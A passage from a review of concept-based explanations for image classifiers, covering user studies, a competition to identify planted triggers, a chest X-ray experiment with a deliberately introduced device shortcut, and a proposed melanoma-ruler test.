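| Melanoma, 2025 | Not measured | Rose by 2.8 points | Not tested |
| Fetal age | No clear change | No clear change on average | Not tested |
| Scenes | Most wanted 32 concepts or fewer | Not measured | Tested indirectly, by predicting the output |
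| Planted triggers | Not measured | Not measured | 29% correct |

The FaCT user study belongs with the studies of preference because volunteers rated how clear the concepts seemed. The black-border experiment with Concept Relevance Propagation tested whether people knew the real reason for the classifier's decision, and concept explanations did better than heat maps.

Concept explanations also work better when users can explore them. In a second part of the competition, Nicolson could test any words and identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All four were objects, which suited his method better than the other kinds of trigger.

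Nicolson obtained a similar result with chest X-rays. He trained a network on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a tube, a pacemaker or another medical device. For "collapsed lung", 44 of the network's 50 most influential sentences referred to devices, compared with 13 of 50 for a network trained on the ordinary data. A doctor seeing that list would have good reason to suspect that the network was detecting the treatment rather than the disease. However, Nicolson had introduced the bias himself, so he knew what to look for.

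Researchers could run a similar experiment on melanoma by adding rulers to the training pictures of melanomas and asking dermatologists whether the ruler had influenced the classifier's diagnosis. Like ConEx's lists of bird parts, the vocabulary in Chanda and colleagues' studies could not reveal the ruler's influence, because every item describes the lesion. A dermatologist who found the listed characteristics in the picture would have no reason to doubt the explanation.
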